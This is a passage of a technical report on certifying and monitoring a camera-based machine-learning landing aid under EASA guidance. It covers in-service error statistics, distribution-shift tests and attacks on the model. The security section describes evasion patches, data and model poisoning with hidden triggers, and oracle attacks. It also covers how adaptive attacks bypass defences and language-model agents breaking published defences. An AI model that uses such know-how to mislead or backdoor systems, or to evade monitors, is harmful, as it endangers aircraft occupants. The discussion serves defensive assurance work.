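Crews who get frequent false alarms could learn to ignore real ones. Christensen and colleagues note that the collision avoidance system now in airliners often gives false alerts, which add to pilots' workload. Christopher Wickens and colleagues looked for this "cry wolf" effect among American air traffic controllers in 2009. Nearly half of the 495 conflict alerts they analysed were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored real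 conflicts or reacted more slowly.

That is encouraging, but the controllers were already watching the traffic and often acted before the alert. Their alerts were also far more likely to be real than the landing aid's would be, so the result is weak evidence of how pilots would treat the landing aid.

The opposite danger is trusting the system too much. EASA expects that as AI becomes more reliable, people will rely on it more without fully understanding how it can fail. In a 1998 simulator study, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues showed airline pilots a false engine-fire message while the other engine instruments read normally, and pilots shut down the healthy engine. A crew who trust the landing aid in the same way will follow a believable symbol even when the view through the window contradicts it. It is therefore wise to assume, as the landing aid's safety calculation does,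 that the crew notice none of the errors the monitor misses.

Surprise makes a handover harder. Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2013. The pilots dealt well with stalls, wind shear and engine failures when these came in the way they had practised, but when the same events came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied much more from pilot to pilot. Pilots who practise a landing-aid failure they know is coming would therefore be poorly prepared for a real one.

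EASA asks applicants to assess whether users will lose skills by relying on the system, and to counter this with training. For the landing aid, training should include unannounced alarms in the simulator, which would also show how long crews take to respond. The developer should design for slow crews. If 1 crew in 20 needs 5 seconds instead of 2 to notice the alarm and decide what to do, the aircraft travels another 210 metres in that time. An error would then have to begin at least 770 metres before touchdown, rather than 560, to leave time for a go-around.

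## Recording flight data and checking whether the safety case still holds

To check whether the fleet still has the error rate that the authority accepted, analysts need records from every approach, including those on which nothing seemed to go wrong, and not just those where the crew went around after an alarm. Under Objective SA-02 in Issue 2, EASA asks the applicant to identify which data the system must record for continuous safety assessment. Under SA-03, the applicant also sets metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking whether the design assumptions still hold.

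### What to record

SA-02 refers to the recording requirements as part of EXP-04, which looks like a leftover from an older numbering. In Issue 2, EXP-04 covers confidence in the output, and EXP-09 covers recording. EASA describes three uses for the recorded data: airlines monitor the safety of their own operations, the applicant checks how the design performs in service, and investigators reconstruct accidents and incidents, which is the only use that requires a crash-protected recorder.

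Recording should start automatically, no later than the system itself, and continue for as long as the system operates. The data must show the nature, time and size of each deviation from expected behaviour, as well as the inputs and outputs around it. They must also reveal trends over longer periods. The landing aid's list might look like this:

| Record for each approach | Main use |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, software and airport database; camera serial number | Tracing errors to a common cause |
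| Time, runway, visibility, surface condition, height and direction of the sun | Checking assumptions about the ODD |
| Brightness, saturation, edges and entropy of the images | Finding distribution shift |
| Runway corners, confidence and calculated position | Measuring errors |
| Monitor scores, alarms and self-test result | Checking the monitor |
| Raw satellite measurements, altitude, attitude and acceleration | Calculating the true position afterwards |
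| Crew actions after an alarm | Checking the assumed response times |
| Camera images | Finding out why an error happened |

The images take up most of the space. An approach produces about 430 of them, or 340 megabytes without compression. It is better to keep every image on board for 30 days, while analysts check the approach against other data, and then delete the ones nobody needs. At five approaches a day, this takes about 50 gigabytes per aircraft. Keeping images only after an alarm would save space, but it would delete the images that analysts most need, because the monitor raises no alarm when it misses an error.

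### Finding errors that nobody noticed

The best way to find undetected errors is to work out afterwards where the aircraft was. The satellite position available in flight may be 3 metres off, but analysts can later correct the raw measurements with data from ground stations, often reducing the error to well under a metre. A computer can then compare the corrected position with the camera-based estimate on all 200,000 approaches a year and list every error over 10 metres.

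Some approaches will have no usable satellite data, for example because of interference. If this affects 5% of approaches, 10,000 a year go unchecked, and analysts must not count these as free of errors. Analysts may be able to fill some gaps with data from the inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, by calculating the aircraft's path backwards from the runway where it landed.

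The comparison also depends on the runway's published coordinates. Wrong coordinates can make a correct camera position look like an error or, as with the monitor, hide a real error. The average ground track of many landings shows where the runway is, so it provides a check on the coordinates.

Human reviewers who watched a random 1% of all approaches would find an undetected error only about once every 50 years. Their time is better spent reviewing approaches that have no reference position, starting with those flown in low sun to a wet runway, and explaining the errors that the computer has listed.

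Crews can report errors that they noticed but the monitor missed, or that they recognised after landing. Powel, in *AI and Data 4 Safety*, calls occurrence reporting "enormously effective", but notes that encoding and analysing the reports takes a lot of work and is hard to do consistently at scale. The reports are also biased. A pilot is more likely to notice a misplaced runway just before touchdown than from 5 km away, and may stop reporting false alarms once they become routine. If reports fell from 30 a year to 15, the system might have improved, or the crews might have become used to it.

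Analysts can measure part of this bias by comparing two sources. Suppose that, over five years, the satellite comparison finds 8 errors that the monitor missed and crews report 5, of which 4 appear on both lists. Crews therefore reported half of the errors that the comparison found. If they reported half of all such errors, the total is

8 × 5 / 4 = 10.

The two lists contain 9 different errors, so about one is missing from both. This estimate assumes that being on one list makes an error no more likely to be on the other. Large errors are easier for both crews and computers to find, so the true total is probably higher.

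### Too few errors to count

Even if analysts found every undetected error, they would learn little from the number. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 approaches without an undetected error, by the same calculation as for testing before approval, and the fleet needs 18 months to fly that many. The true rate would have to be about 1 in 430,000 for the fleet to have an even chance of completing them all without one.

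It is no easier to show that the rate has risen. If the expected number of errors in a year is *λ*, the probability of exactly *k* errors is

P(*k*) = e^(−*λ*) *λ*ᵏ / *k*!.

The landing aid is expected to have 2 undetected errors a year. Suppose analysts raise an alarm when the number of errors reaches a set threshold, and the true rate then triples to 6 a year.

| Alarm threshold | False alarm if the rate is still 2 a year | Alarm if the rate has tripled |
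|---|---|---|
| 4 errors in a year | 14% | 85% |
| 5 errors in a year | 5.3% | 71% |
| 6 errors in a year | 1.7% | 55% |
| 9 errors in two years | 2.1% | 84% |

With the threshold at 6, analysts would miss a tripled rate in almost half of all years. Waiting for two years of data helps, but by then the fleet will probably have had about 12 undetected errors instead of 4. The figures also assume that analysts find every error. If they found only half, they would expect 1 a year. They could then set the threshold at 4 for a similar false-alarm rate, but would catch a tripled rate only 35% of the time.

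Analysts should still investigate each undetected error as soon as they find it. A single case could reveal a misleading strip of pavement at one airport, and analysts don't need statistics to know that other crews will encounter it too.

### Events that happen more often

Because harmful errors are rare, analysts have to rely mainly on precursors, which are less serious events with some of the same causes. EASA asks for data on near misses and on trends that might reduce the safety margin.

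For the landing aid, a near miss could be a sideways error of 5 to 10 metres. Suppose there are normally 100 near misses a quarter. An alarm set to go off at 122 would do so falsely in 1.8% of quarters when the rate is normal, and would detect a 50% increase in 99% of quarters. Counting near misses is most useful for detecting gradual changes, such as a lens slowly becoming scratched. It gives no warning of a sudden change, such as a new strip of pavement that shifts the estimated centreline by 12.5 metres.

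The 38 errors a year that the monitor catches are another precursor. If the network's error rate triples, this number triples too, and the increase is obvious within months. But if the monitor's catch rate drops from 95% to 85% while the network stays the same, undetected errors triple from 2 a year to 6, while caught errors only fall from 38 to 34, which could easily be chance.

Analysts can detect a fall in the monitor's catch rate sooner if they measure how far each error's score was above or below the alarm threshold. If the scores follow a bell curve, as in the earlier example of setting the threshold, the average error scores 1.64 standard deviations above the threshold at a 95% catch rate and 1.04 above it at 85%. With 40 errors a year, including those found afterwards, and a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, analysts would detect this fall about 96% of the time using the average score, compared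 with 55% by counting undetected errors. Using the average would work less well if the monitor had stopped detecting just one kind of error, because the other errors' scores would not change.

### Testing for distribution shift

Analysts can also look for changes in the images before any errors appear. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) distinguishes feature drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the relationship between the inputs and the correct answers. Suppose a technician replaces the camera's lens with one that magnifies 2% more. The same image now means that the aircraft is 2% further from the runway, which is 20 metres at a distance of 1 km. The images' brightness and edges may look normal, so analysts can find this concept drift only by measuring errors.

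Feature drift requires a two-sample test, which compares an old set of measurements with a new one. In the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, analysts calculate, for every level of brightness, what share of approaches in each set was darker. The largest difference between the two shares is *D*. If the sets contain *n* and *m* approaches, the rule is:

alarm if *D* > *c*√((*n* + *m*)/(*nm*)).

Setting *c* to 1.63 gives a 1% chance of a false alarm. Each approach should contribute a single average, because its 430 images are nearly identical and counting them separately would make the sample look much larger than it is.

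With 15,000 approaches from development and 16,700 from a month of service, the alarm threshold is 0.018. If 12% of the development approaches and 15% of the new ones are darker than a certain level, the difference of 0.03 triggers an alarm, although the reason may only be that it is winter. Once there are enough data, it is therefore better to compare each month with the same month in an earlier year.

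A fleet-wide test can also miss an important change at one airport. If the fleet uses 200 airports equally, new lights at one of them affect 0.5% of approaches and can raise *D* by at most 0.005. Analysts could instead compare the 83 approaches flown there in a month with 500 earlier ones. The 1% threshold is then 0.19, but running this test for all 200 airports would produce about two false alarms a month. Raising the threshold to 0.27 keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 1% a month. If the new lights clearly brightened half of the images, *D* could reach 0.5, so the test would still have a good chance of detecting the change.

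By then, crews would have been flying with the new lights for up to a month. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares detectors by how long they take as well as by whether they find the shift. It also cites evidence that even models built for a particular field cope with some kinds of shift better than others. An alarm from a two-sample test is therefore a reason to measure the model's errors under the new conditions, but it does not show that the model has become unsafe.

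### Adding up small increases

A cumulative-sum chart is useful when an error rate rises and stays up, but no single month looks alarming. For the errors that the monitor catches, the expected number is about 3.2 a month. If analysts find *x* of them in month *t*, they calculate

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − 5),

and investigate when *S* reaches 5. They subtract 5 because it lies between the normal rate of 3.2 and a doubled rate of 6.3. In ordinary months, the chart tends to fall back to zero, and when the rate has doubled it tends to climb.

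| Month | Errors caught | *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 |

The chart reaches the threshold in month 5. It was last at zero in month 1, which suggests the rise began around then, so analysts can look for something that changed at that time. On average, this chart would detect a doubled rate in about four months and raise a false alarm once every 22 years.

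Those averages are calculated as if the expected number were the same every month. But low sun and wet runways may be more common in winter, and three-quarters of the landing aid's errors happen when both are present. Analysts would then have to subtract more than 5 in winter and less than 5 in summer, or they would get false alarms every year.

### The monitoring plan

The applicant can now fill in the metrics, targets, thresholds and evaluation periods that SA-03 requires.

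| Metric | Expected | Investigate if | Evaluation period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the monitor missed | 2 a year | 6 or more | Year |
| Errors the monitor caught | 38 a year | The cumulative sum reaches 5 | Month |
| Monitor's average margin on errors | 1.64 standard deviations | Below 1.31 | Year |
| Near misses of 5 to 10 metres | 400 a year | 122 or more | Quarter |
| Approaches in low sun on a wet runway | 2% | Above 2.5% | Year |
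| Brightness at each airport | Same as before | *D* above 0.27 | Month |

The fifth row is a check on the assumed mix of conditions, because a rise from 2% to 2.5% would by itself add about 8 errors a year.

Each threshold produces few false alarms, but together they would produce at least one in about one year out of four. That seems acceptable, because a false alarm here creates some work for the analysts and does not interrupt a landing. If the plan had 50 metrics, the analysts would be investigating chance results most of the time.

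For aircraft, EASA suggests that applicants could implement SA-03 through candidate certification maintenance requirements (CCMRs), but does not explain how. In conventional aircraft, CCMRs deal with failures that go unnoticed in normal use, such as a stuck backup valve. If the safety analysis depends on somebody checking the valve at fixed intervals, that check becomes a candidate, and the manufacturer, the airlines and the authority decide whether to make it mandatory or leave it to the ordinary maintenance programme.

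Like the stuck valve, a learned component that has slowly become less accurate can go on working for months before anyone notices, so the interval between checks matters in the same way. If the rate of undetected errors triples at a random moment, the fleet has 4 extra errors a year until somebody finds the change. If analysts used a check that was certain to find it, the fleet would have an average of 2 extra errors before discovery with yearly checks, 0.5 with quarterly checks and 0.17 with monthly checks.

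The comparison is imperfect because a mechanic can see whether a valve is stuck, while a yearly count of undetected errors misses a tripled rate 45% of the time. Conventional certification maintenance requirements also cover hidden failures that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome, whereas EASA will at first accept learned components only at level C or below. The landing aid might therefore never qualify for a mandatory check unless the authority adapted the usual criteria.

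Binding European rules already impose the equivalent duty in air traffic management. When an air traffic service provider changes its system, its safety assessment must include monitoring criteria to show that the service continues to meet its safety criteria. Other providers, such as those that supply surveillance data, must monitor whether their service still behaves as specified. EASA says domains other than airworthiness will need specific guidance on how to apply SA-03.

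A good plan can satisfy SA-02 and SA-03, but someone must also carry out the plan. Provision ORG-03 requires the organisation to run a continuous safety assessment based on operational data and in-service events, take account of users' evaluations, and resolve the problems it finds. ORG-05 adds a way for suppliers, users and others to report possible risks.

The draft rules keep this approach. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that under NPA 2025-07, organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of the draft Issue 3, says the draft includes a "continuous risk assessment" after a system enters service. The post also describes "shadow operations", in which a system runs to gather real-world data. The landing aid could do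 this with its display switched off, so its errors would harm nobody, but a fleet of the same size would still need 18 months to collect 300,000 approaches.

### Updating the safety assessment

EASA suggests that analysts repeat the initial safety assessment with data from service to check whether the safety margin is shrinking. Suppose the later comparison shows 52 misplaced runways in a year of 200,000 approaches, and the monitor missed 6 of them.

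| | Assumed at approval | Measured in service | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model errors per 10,000 approaches | 2 | 2.6 | 1.9 to 3.4 |
| Share of errors the monitor missed | 5% | 12% | 4% to 23% |
| Undetected errors per 100,000 approaches | 1 | 3 | 1.1 to 6.5 |

The safety case no longer holds, because even the low end of the range for undetected errors is above the limit of 1 in 100,000, although the network's error rate could still be 2 in 10,000 and the monitor could still be missing only 5% of errors. The monitor probably contributed more to the increase in undetected errors than the network, since its miss rate more than doubled while the network's error rate rose by 30%.

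Analysts should then repeat the calculation for each difficult condition, because the overall rate can stay the same while errors become more common in one condition and less common in another. They should also replace assumed crew response times with measured ones.

### Who may use the data

All of this depends on airlines sharing their records. If ten airlines each flew a tenth of the approaches, each would have about one undetected error in five years. With pooled data, analysts would see all of them, two a year, as well as the precursors. If airlines flying a quarter of the approaches refused to take part, collecting data on 300,000 approaches would take two years instead of 18 months.

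The records also show what individual pilots did. According to Halldale, the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, wants such data protected from commercial exploitation and punitive use. It would allow the data to be used only with pilots' collective consent, and wants an agreement to compensate pilots if a system built on the data makes money.

Protecting pilots from punishment also makes sense for safety, because pilots who expect to be blamed will report less. Analysts rarely need to know who was flying, so the airline can remove names before it sends the records to the manufacturer. The commercial conditions are harder to reconcile with the process, because the ECA wants use of the data to stay "strictly within the scope of the originally certified system", which could prevent the manufacturer from using an image of an error to train a corrected model. The parties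 would do well to settle this before the first flight, since otherwise a manufacturer could find a dangerous error and lack permission to use the evidence.

The ECA also demands that the way AI systems produce their outputs be transparent, open to scrutiny and accessible after a failure. Good records partly meet this demand. Because the landing aid's weights stay fixed, an investigator with the original images, the same software and the same type of computer can reproduce the output. The investigator can then cover the wet part of the runway in the image, run the network again and see whether the error disappears. This may show what triggered the error without fully explaining how the network reached its answer. No recorder can satisfy the ECA if its objection to "black box" systems means that somebody must be able to follow every step of the network's reasoning.

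### Learned systems in service

Confirmed examples of approved learned components in service are hard to find. Dubois wrote in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first airborne application would probably be a system that warns pilots of a runway overrun, followed by traffic detection. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reported in June 2026 that a traffic detection system was "potentially certified early in 2026", with continuous safety assessment once in service, but did not confirm that EASA had certified it.

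The best-documented candidate in air traffic control is a tool for spacing aircraft as they land. Controllers normally keep a fixed distance between aircraft so that the wake of one does not endanger the next. In a strong headwind, aircraft cover that distance more slowly, so fewer can land each hour. Time-based separation instead keeps the time between them constant. The tool shows the controller how far the following aircraft should be behind the leading one, which requires predicting how fast the following aircraft will fly.

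In *Runway Throughput Enhancement Solutions*, Cappellazzo says time-based separation is used at Heathrow, Gatwick and Amsterdam. He describes a machine-learned version separately and names no airport that uses it, so his list is not evidence that a learned system is in service.

The learned version comes from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, whose COAST service trains models on each airport's own flight and weather data. *A Framework to Use Machine Learning and Provide Assurance*, by De Petris, De Visscher and colleagues, describes one model that predicts how long the following aircraft will take to reach the runway and another that adds a buffer for uncertainty. Developers then test the predictions separately for conditions such as aircraft type and runway. If the error rate for a condition is too high, or there are too few data to be confident, the tool uses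 a conservative method for that condition.

In its use case on this tool, EASA sets limits based on how aircraft are spaced today in light winds. For example, if aircraft flew exactly at the displayed distance, no more than 1% of pairs could be closer in time than the closest 1% are now.

Neither source gives a monitoring plan. De Petris and colleagues leave live monitoring outside their framework. In EASA's use case, the part of the tool that calculates the distance records no operational data, and the organisation that builds it into the air traffic system is expected to add the recording function.

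Such a plan would be much easier to write than the one for the landing aid. After each landing, analysts can use radar data to measure how long the aircraft took to fly the displayed distance, so they can check every prediction against the correct answer. An airport with 36 landings an hour for 15 hours a day produces 10,000 pairs in 19 days, and about 100 of them should fall below the 1% mark. With an alarm set at 122, analysts would catch a rise from 1% to 1.5% about 99% of the time. For the landing aid, they need a quarter's worth of near misses to get equally strong evidence.

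They could also repeat the tests for each aircraft type and return a type to the conservative method if its error rate had risen. This would take weeks for common types, but a type that landed twice a day would produce only about 7 such events a year, again too few to reveal anything but a large change. Retraining the models would also take local work because each airport needs its own models, and EUROCONTROL acknowledged in 2024 that this "remains a constraint".

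## Assessing and detecting attacks on the learned component

Suppose the fleet's records show that the landing aid misplaced the same runway three times in a week. The airport may have laid new pavement, or somebody may have deliberately put an object beside the runway. The error rates in the safety case, such as 2 misplaced runways in 10,000 approaches, apply only when nobody is trying to mislead the aid. A scene that confuses the network might arise by chance once in a million approaches, but an attacker who has discovered it can recreate it at will.

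### Evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks

In Issue 2, EASA suggests that applicants consider three types of attack. In an evasion attack, the attacker finds a small change to the model's inputs that causes a large change in its output. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters data to make the model behave as the attacker chooses. In an oracle attack, the attacker gives the model carefully designed inputs and studies the outputs to learn how it works.

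| Attack | Stage of the life cycle | Possible effect on the landing aid |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Operation | Believable guidance to the wrong place at one airport |
| Poisoning | Data collection, labelling, training and retraining | Normal behaviour except in circumstances the attacker chose |
| Oracle | Any time the attacker can run the model | None directly, but the attacker learns where the model is weak |

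If the network misplaces the runway, the failure is major whether an attacker or glare caused it. But an attacker can look for a scene that causes this error and that a monitor using the same camera also misses, so the monitor's 95% catch rate may not apply to attacks.

An attacker can poison a pre-trained component as well as the developer's own images. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, a page on a draft European standard for AI cybersecurity, calls this model poisoning and distinguishes it from data poisoning. A developer who builds the landing aid from a downloaded image network therefore has to check that network as well as the images.

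An attacker could use misleading scenes to poison the landing aid's model if the developer later retrains it on images from service. Such scenes can't poison the model during flight because its weights stay fixed. The draft rules also forbid learning during operation, according to Halldale.

Spot checks are a poor defence against a small number of altered images. If an attacker has changed 50 of 500,000 training images, a reviewer who checks a random 1% has a 60% chance of seeing none of them. The final test may also miss the problem, since its images probably do not include the circumstances the attacker chose. A more effective defence is to record where each image came from and store a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A fingerprint cannot show that an image was already false when it arrived, so the developer also has to check the supplier.

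Oracle attacks can help a competitor copy the model, and EASA warns that they also give attackers the knowledge to design more harmful attacks. Protecting the landing aid therefore means controlling access to spare units and to any training simulator that contains the real network.

### The security assessment

For aircraft, the starting point is EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020). An AMC, or acceptable means of compliance, is a method that EASA accepts for meeting a rule, although applicants may propose another. This one deals with "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction", which includes hacking. Applied to the landing aid, its risk assessment would go roughly like this:

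1. The applicant describes the security environment, including what it assumes about other organisations. For example, it may assume that airlines control who can use their maintenance laptops.
2. It lists the assets to protect, such as the model file, the airport database and the link from the camera.
3. It traces the paths an attacker could take to each asset.
4. It works out how a successful attack would affect safety.
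5. It judges how difficult the attack would be, given the protection already in place.
6. If the combination of severity and difficulty is unacceptable, it adds protection, checks that the protection works and assesses the risk again.

The fifth step replaces the failure probability used in the safety assessment with a judgement of the skill, equipment and access an attack would need. Engineers can estimate how often the sun will be low over a wet runway, but they have no comparable figure for how often someone will decide to attack.

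Whether a threat is acceptable also depends on the aircraft. In EASA's example, a threat with a potentially major effect may be unacceptable on a large aeroplane, depending on the level of threat, but acceptable on a large helicopter. The same landing aid could therefore need more protection on an airliner than on a large helicopter.

EASA builds three objectives for learned components on this process. Under IS-01, the applicant identifies the security risks that affect safety, for the system and its data sets, including the threats that machine learning adds. Under IS-02, the applicant documents how it will reduce these risks. EASA refers applicants to a 2021 report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, for protective measures specific to machine learning. It notes that some of these measures match learning assurance objectives. Under IS-03, the applicant verifies that the protection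 reduces the risks to an acceptable level.

IS-01 matters most for attacks that the older process handles poorly. An object beside a runway can change the landing aid's input without any electronic interaction with the aircraft. An applicant who considered only hacking could leave out this threat, although it is a clear case of evasion. Conventional assessments also concentrate on the aircraft, while training data are stored on the developer's computers.

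IS-03 is the hardest of the three to satisfy. AMC 20-42 calls for analysis, security-oriented robustness testing, inspections and reviews, and, when necessary, tests from an adversary's point of view. The statistics used for ordinary errors do not apply to these adversarial tests. A series of error-free test approaches puts an upper limit on the error rate, but 300 failed attacks show only that those attempts failed, because the next attacker will not choose a method at random.

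EASA mentions STRIP as one way to check a model for poisoning before it enters service. Yansong Gao and colleagues proposed the technique in 2019 for networks that sort inputs into classes. The tester blends other images into a suspect image and compares the network's answers. The answers normally vary, but they stay unusually constant if a hidden trigger in the suspect image controls the network. The landing aid outputs coordinates instead of classes, so the developer would have to adapt STRIP and show that the new version works. STRIP also relies on the trigger working on almost any image, and an attacker could choose one that works only at a particular runway.

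The draft Issue 3 keeps security among the assessments that every applicant must perform in full, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*.

### How well published defences hold up

Developers can train a network on altered images, filter its inputs, or add a detector for suspicious patterns. These defences usually do well against the attacks used to design them, but an attacker who knows about a defence can design an attack to get around it. Researchers call this an adaptive attack.

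*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng et al., 2025) tested 11 defences against 13 kinds of patch attack on 11 detection networks. A patch is a pattern that misleads a network when it appears in the network's view. Adaptive attacks substantially bypassed the existing defences, though those with complex or random elements resisted relatively well. Adding more varied patches to the training data improved existing defences by about 15 points on a standard measure of detection accuracy, which suggests that the defences had depended heavily on which patches their designers included.

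Breaking a defence used to take an expert, which gave developers some protection. *AutoAdvExBench* (Nicholas Carlini, Javier Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could break published defences for image classifiers without human help. On real research code, the best agent broke about a fifth of the defences. AI agents have become much better at security work since then, so that figure is probably out of date.

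A few defences come with a mathematical guarantee that holds against any adaptive attack within stated limits. In 2022, a defence by Chong Xiang, Saeed Mahloujifar and Prateek Mittal guaranteed the right answer on 62% of images in a standard 1,000-class test, against any square patch covering 2% of the image. Finding a runway is a different task, so this percentage does not apply to it. But a guarantee for around 62% of approaches would be far too weak to support the landing aid's safety case by itself, and it would not cover larger patches.

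Runtime monitors do not automatically fill this gap. In the tests by Dario and colleagues, they missed many errors even though nobody was searching for the monitors' weak points. The landing aid's security case should therefore rest mainly on evidence that does not come from the camera, such as the satellite position, the inertial sensors and the runway's published width, so that an attacker would have to falsify several sources consistently.

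### Why the protection wears out faster

EASA expects the protection of a learned component to degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology, because there are no generally recognised measures that have proved effective in all cases. It asks for designs that can "fail safely and securely" when attacked in ways nobody foresaw.

Repairs also take longer. A programmer can often fix a security flaw in ordinary avionics code by correcting a few lines. If researchers publish an attack that works on the landing aid's type of network, there is no single faulty weight to correct, and the fleet may have to fly with a known weakness until the authority approves a retrained model.

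An invented example shows how this affects the interval between assessments. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that someone finds a way around the protection of an ordinary avionics unit, and a 30% chance for the landing aid. After three years, the chance that the protection is still sound is 86% for the ordinary unit and 34% for the landing aid. If three years is a reasonable interval for the ordinary unit, the landing aid would need reassessing every five months to keep the same level of confidence.

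AMC 20-42 sets no fixed interval for reviews. EASA asks the applicant to assess threats not foreseen in earlier assessments, and to tell operators and the authority promptly if one is unacceptable. For the landing aid, a review twice a year would be sensible, with an extra one whenever the model changes, somebody publishes a relevant attack or the fleet's records contain an unexplained cluster of errors.

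Each review should repeat the fifth step of the assessment, because an attack can become easier even if the landing aid stays the same. An attack that once took a skilled team weeks may need much less skill and time if software can do part of the work. Reviewers should first revise the ratings for attacks through ordinary computer systems, such as the developer's image store, a labelling contractor's network and an airline's maintenance laptops. Automation helps much less with an attack that requires somebody to place an object beside a runway.

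### Interference with satellite navigation

Attackers already manipulate aircraft inputs on a large scale by interfering with satellite navigation. Jamming drowns out the satellites' weak signals, so the receiver can no longer determine its position. Spoofing replaces them with false signals, so the receiver may report a wrong position without indicating a fault.

The International Air Transport Association (IATA) and EASA announced in June 2025 that losses of GPS signal had risen by 220% between 2021 and 2024, according to airline flight data. OPSGROUP, an association of flight operations staff, estimated in September 2024 that the number of flights affected by spoofing had grown from about 300 a day in January to about 1,500 a day in August. The Swedish Transport Agency counted 733 reports of interference in Swedish airspace in 2025 by late August, compared with 55 in all of 2023. All three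 figures rose steeply, although they measure different things and some of the increase in reports may reflect greater awareness.

The first danger for the landing aid is losing its monitor. Suppose jamming removes the satellite position on 5% of approaches, or 10,000 a year, and the remaining checks catch none of the model's errors. The model would misplace the runway on 2 of these approaches, and both errors would reach the crew. With the 1.9 undetected errors expected on the other 190,000 approaches, the total would be 3.9 a year, nearly twice the limit. The aid should therefore withdraw its guidance when the satellite position is missing, unless the developer has shown that the other checks are good enough.

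Spoofing can make a correct camera position look wrong. If it affected 1% of approaches and moved the satellite position by more than the monitor's threshold each time, it would add about 2,000 false alarms a year, doubling the current number. It would also make satellite guidance a dangerous fallback.

The same false signals can mislead the analysts who later use the satellite measurements to find undetected errors. Corrections from ground stations remove ordinary inaccuracies, but not the errors caused by forged signals. Analysts should therefore treat spoofed approaches like those with no satellite data.

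Interference is fairly easy to distinguish from a broken receiver. If each receiver fails on 1 in 10,000 flights, the chance that three particular aircraft all suffer independent failures on their current flights is 1 in a trillion. When several aircraft lose satellite positioning in the same area and recover after leaving it, the cause is almost certainly external. Spoofing can also make an aircraft's satellite-derived position jump by kilometres while its inertial sensors show steady flight.

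### Telling an attack from a fault

Under AMC 20-42, the applicant must consider whether an attack caused an occurrence in service. Most of the evidence comes from the place and time of the occurrence, other sensors, and the files on board.

| Evidence | Fault | Distribution shift | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place and time | Follows one aircraft or camera | Follows a season, a type of surface or a known change at an airport | Starts without a known change, and may stop and return |
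| Other sensors | The faulty sensor disagrees with the rest wherever the aircraft flies | The camera disagrees with the rest in the same conditions | The camera disagrees at one place, or several aircraft receive the same false position |
| Model and data files | A few random differences on one aircraft | Files match the approved versions | Files may match, or several aircraft may have the same unapproved version |

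Several errors at one airport are stronger evidence of a common cause if they also occur close together in time. If the 40 yearly errors occurred at random across 200 airports, there would be a 20% chance that at least one airport had three or more in a year. The chance that three occurred at one airport within the same week would be about 1 in 10,000 a year. The real chance is higher, because bad weather can produce several errors in a few days. Analysts should therefore first compare the approaches with others flown in the same conditions.

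Even then, most clusters of errors that share a cause will have an innocent explanation, because airports build and repaint much more often than anyone attacks them. A newly paved strip could produce the same errors as a deliberately placed object. The quickest way to tell which is responsible is to ask the airport what it has changed and send somebody to look.

The files need a more systematic check. The landing aid's records include the model's version number, but an attacker could replace the model without changing the number. The system should therefore record a fingerprint of the model, the software and the airport database before each approach. EASA also asks for proper means of protecting the integrity of data collected for continuous safety assessment, since an attacker who can edit the records can hide the attack.

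Investigators can replay the images recorded in flight through an approved copy of the model. If the copy gives a different position from the one recorded in flight, something was wrong on board, such as damaged memory or an altered file. If it gives the same wrong position, the cause lies in the scene, the camera or the approved model itself. To check for poisoning, the developer can trace training images similar to the recorded ones to their source, retrain without those from any suspect supplier, and see whether the error disappears. The developer should repeat the retraining several times, because even two models trained on the same data can differ.

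The airline should not wait to learn the cause before protecting its crews. It can stop using the aid at the affected airport on the first day. If the cause is new pavement, that restriction is enough until the developer has corrected the model, but an attacker can move to another airport, and may do so because of the restriction.

### Duties to detect, respond and report

European law now requires much of this work through a set of rules called Part-IS. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1645* (2022) covers aircraft design and production organisations and airports. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/203* (2023) covers most airlines, maintenance organisations and air traffic service providers, among others, as well as the authorities. It exempts some organisations that deal only with small aircraft.

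According to EASA, the first regulation began to apply on 16 October 2025 and the second on 22 February 2026. The provider of EGNOS, the European system that improves the accuracy of satellite navigation, had to comply from 1 January 2026. Mondaq reports that, under EASA's guidance, organisations have another 18 months from February 2026, until August 2027, to show that their arrangements are operating and effective.

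Both regulations require organisations to manage security risks that could affect aviation safety, to detect incidents, and to respond and recover. The European Commission distinguishes an event, which may be only a sign of a possible breach or a previously unknown situation relevant to security, from an incident, which has an "actual adverse effect". For example, a technician who finds that the fingerprint of a landing aid's model does not match the approved one has found an event, and has to report it internally before anybody knows whether it is an incident. It is an incident if the investigation shows that somebody replaced the model and degraded the system's security.

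The airline must notify its authority as soon as it learns of an incident or vulnerability that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety, and send a report within 72 hours unless exceptional circumstances prevent it. If the problem affects an aircraft system, the airline must also tell the holder of the design approval. It then sends a follow-up report on how it is recovering and preventing a repeat. These duties apply alongside ordinary safety reporting, so one attack on the landing aid could require both kinds of report.

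Replaying images, inspecting an airport and retraining a model take much longer than three days, so the first report will often have to describe an unexplained error with signs of an attack. The report is still worth sending because every aircraft in the fleet uses the same model, and a successful attack on one airline could work on the others. The Commission also requires authorities to have procedures for promptly sharing relevant information with other authorities and the organisations at risk.

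## Deciding whether a fleet is unsafe and ordering corrective action

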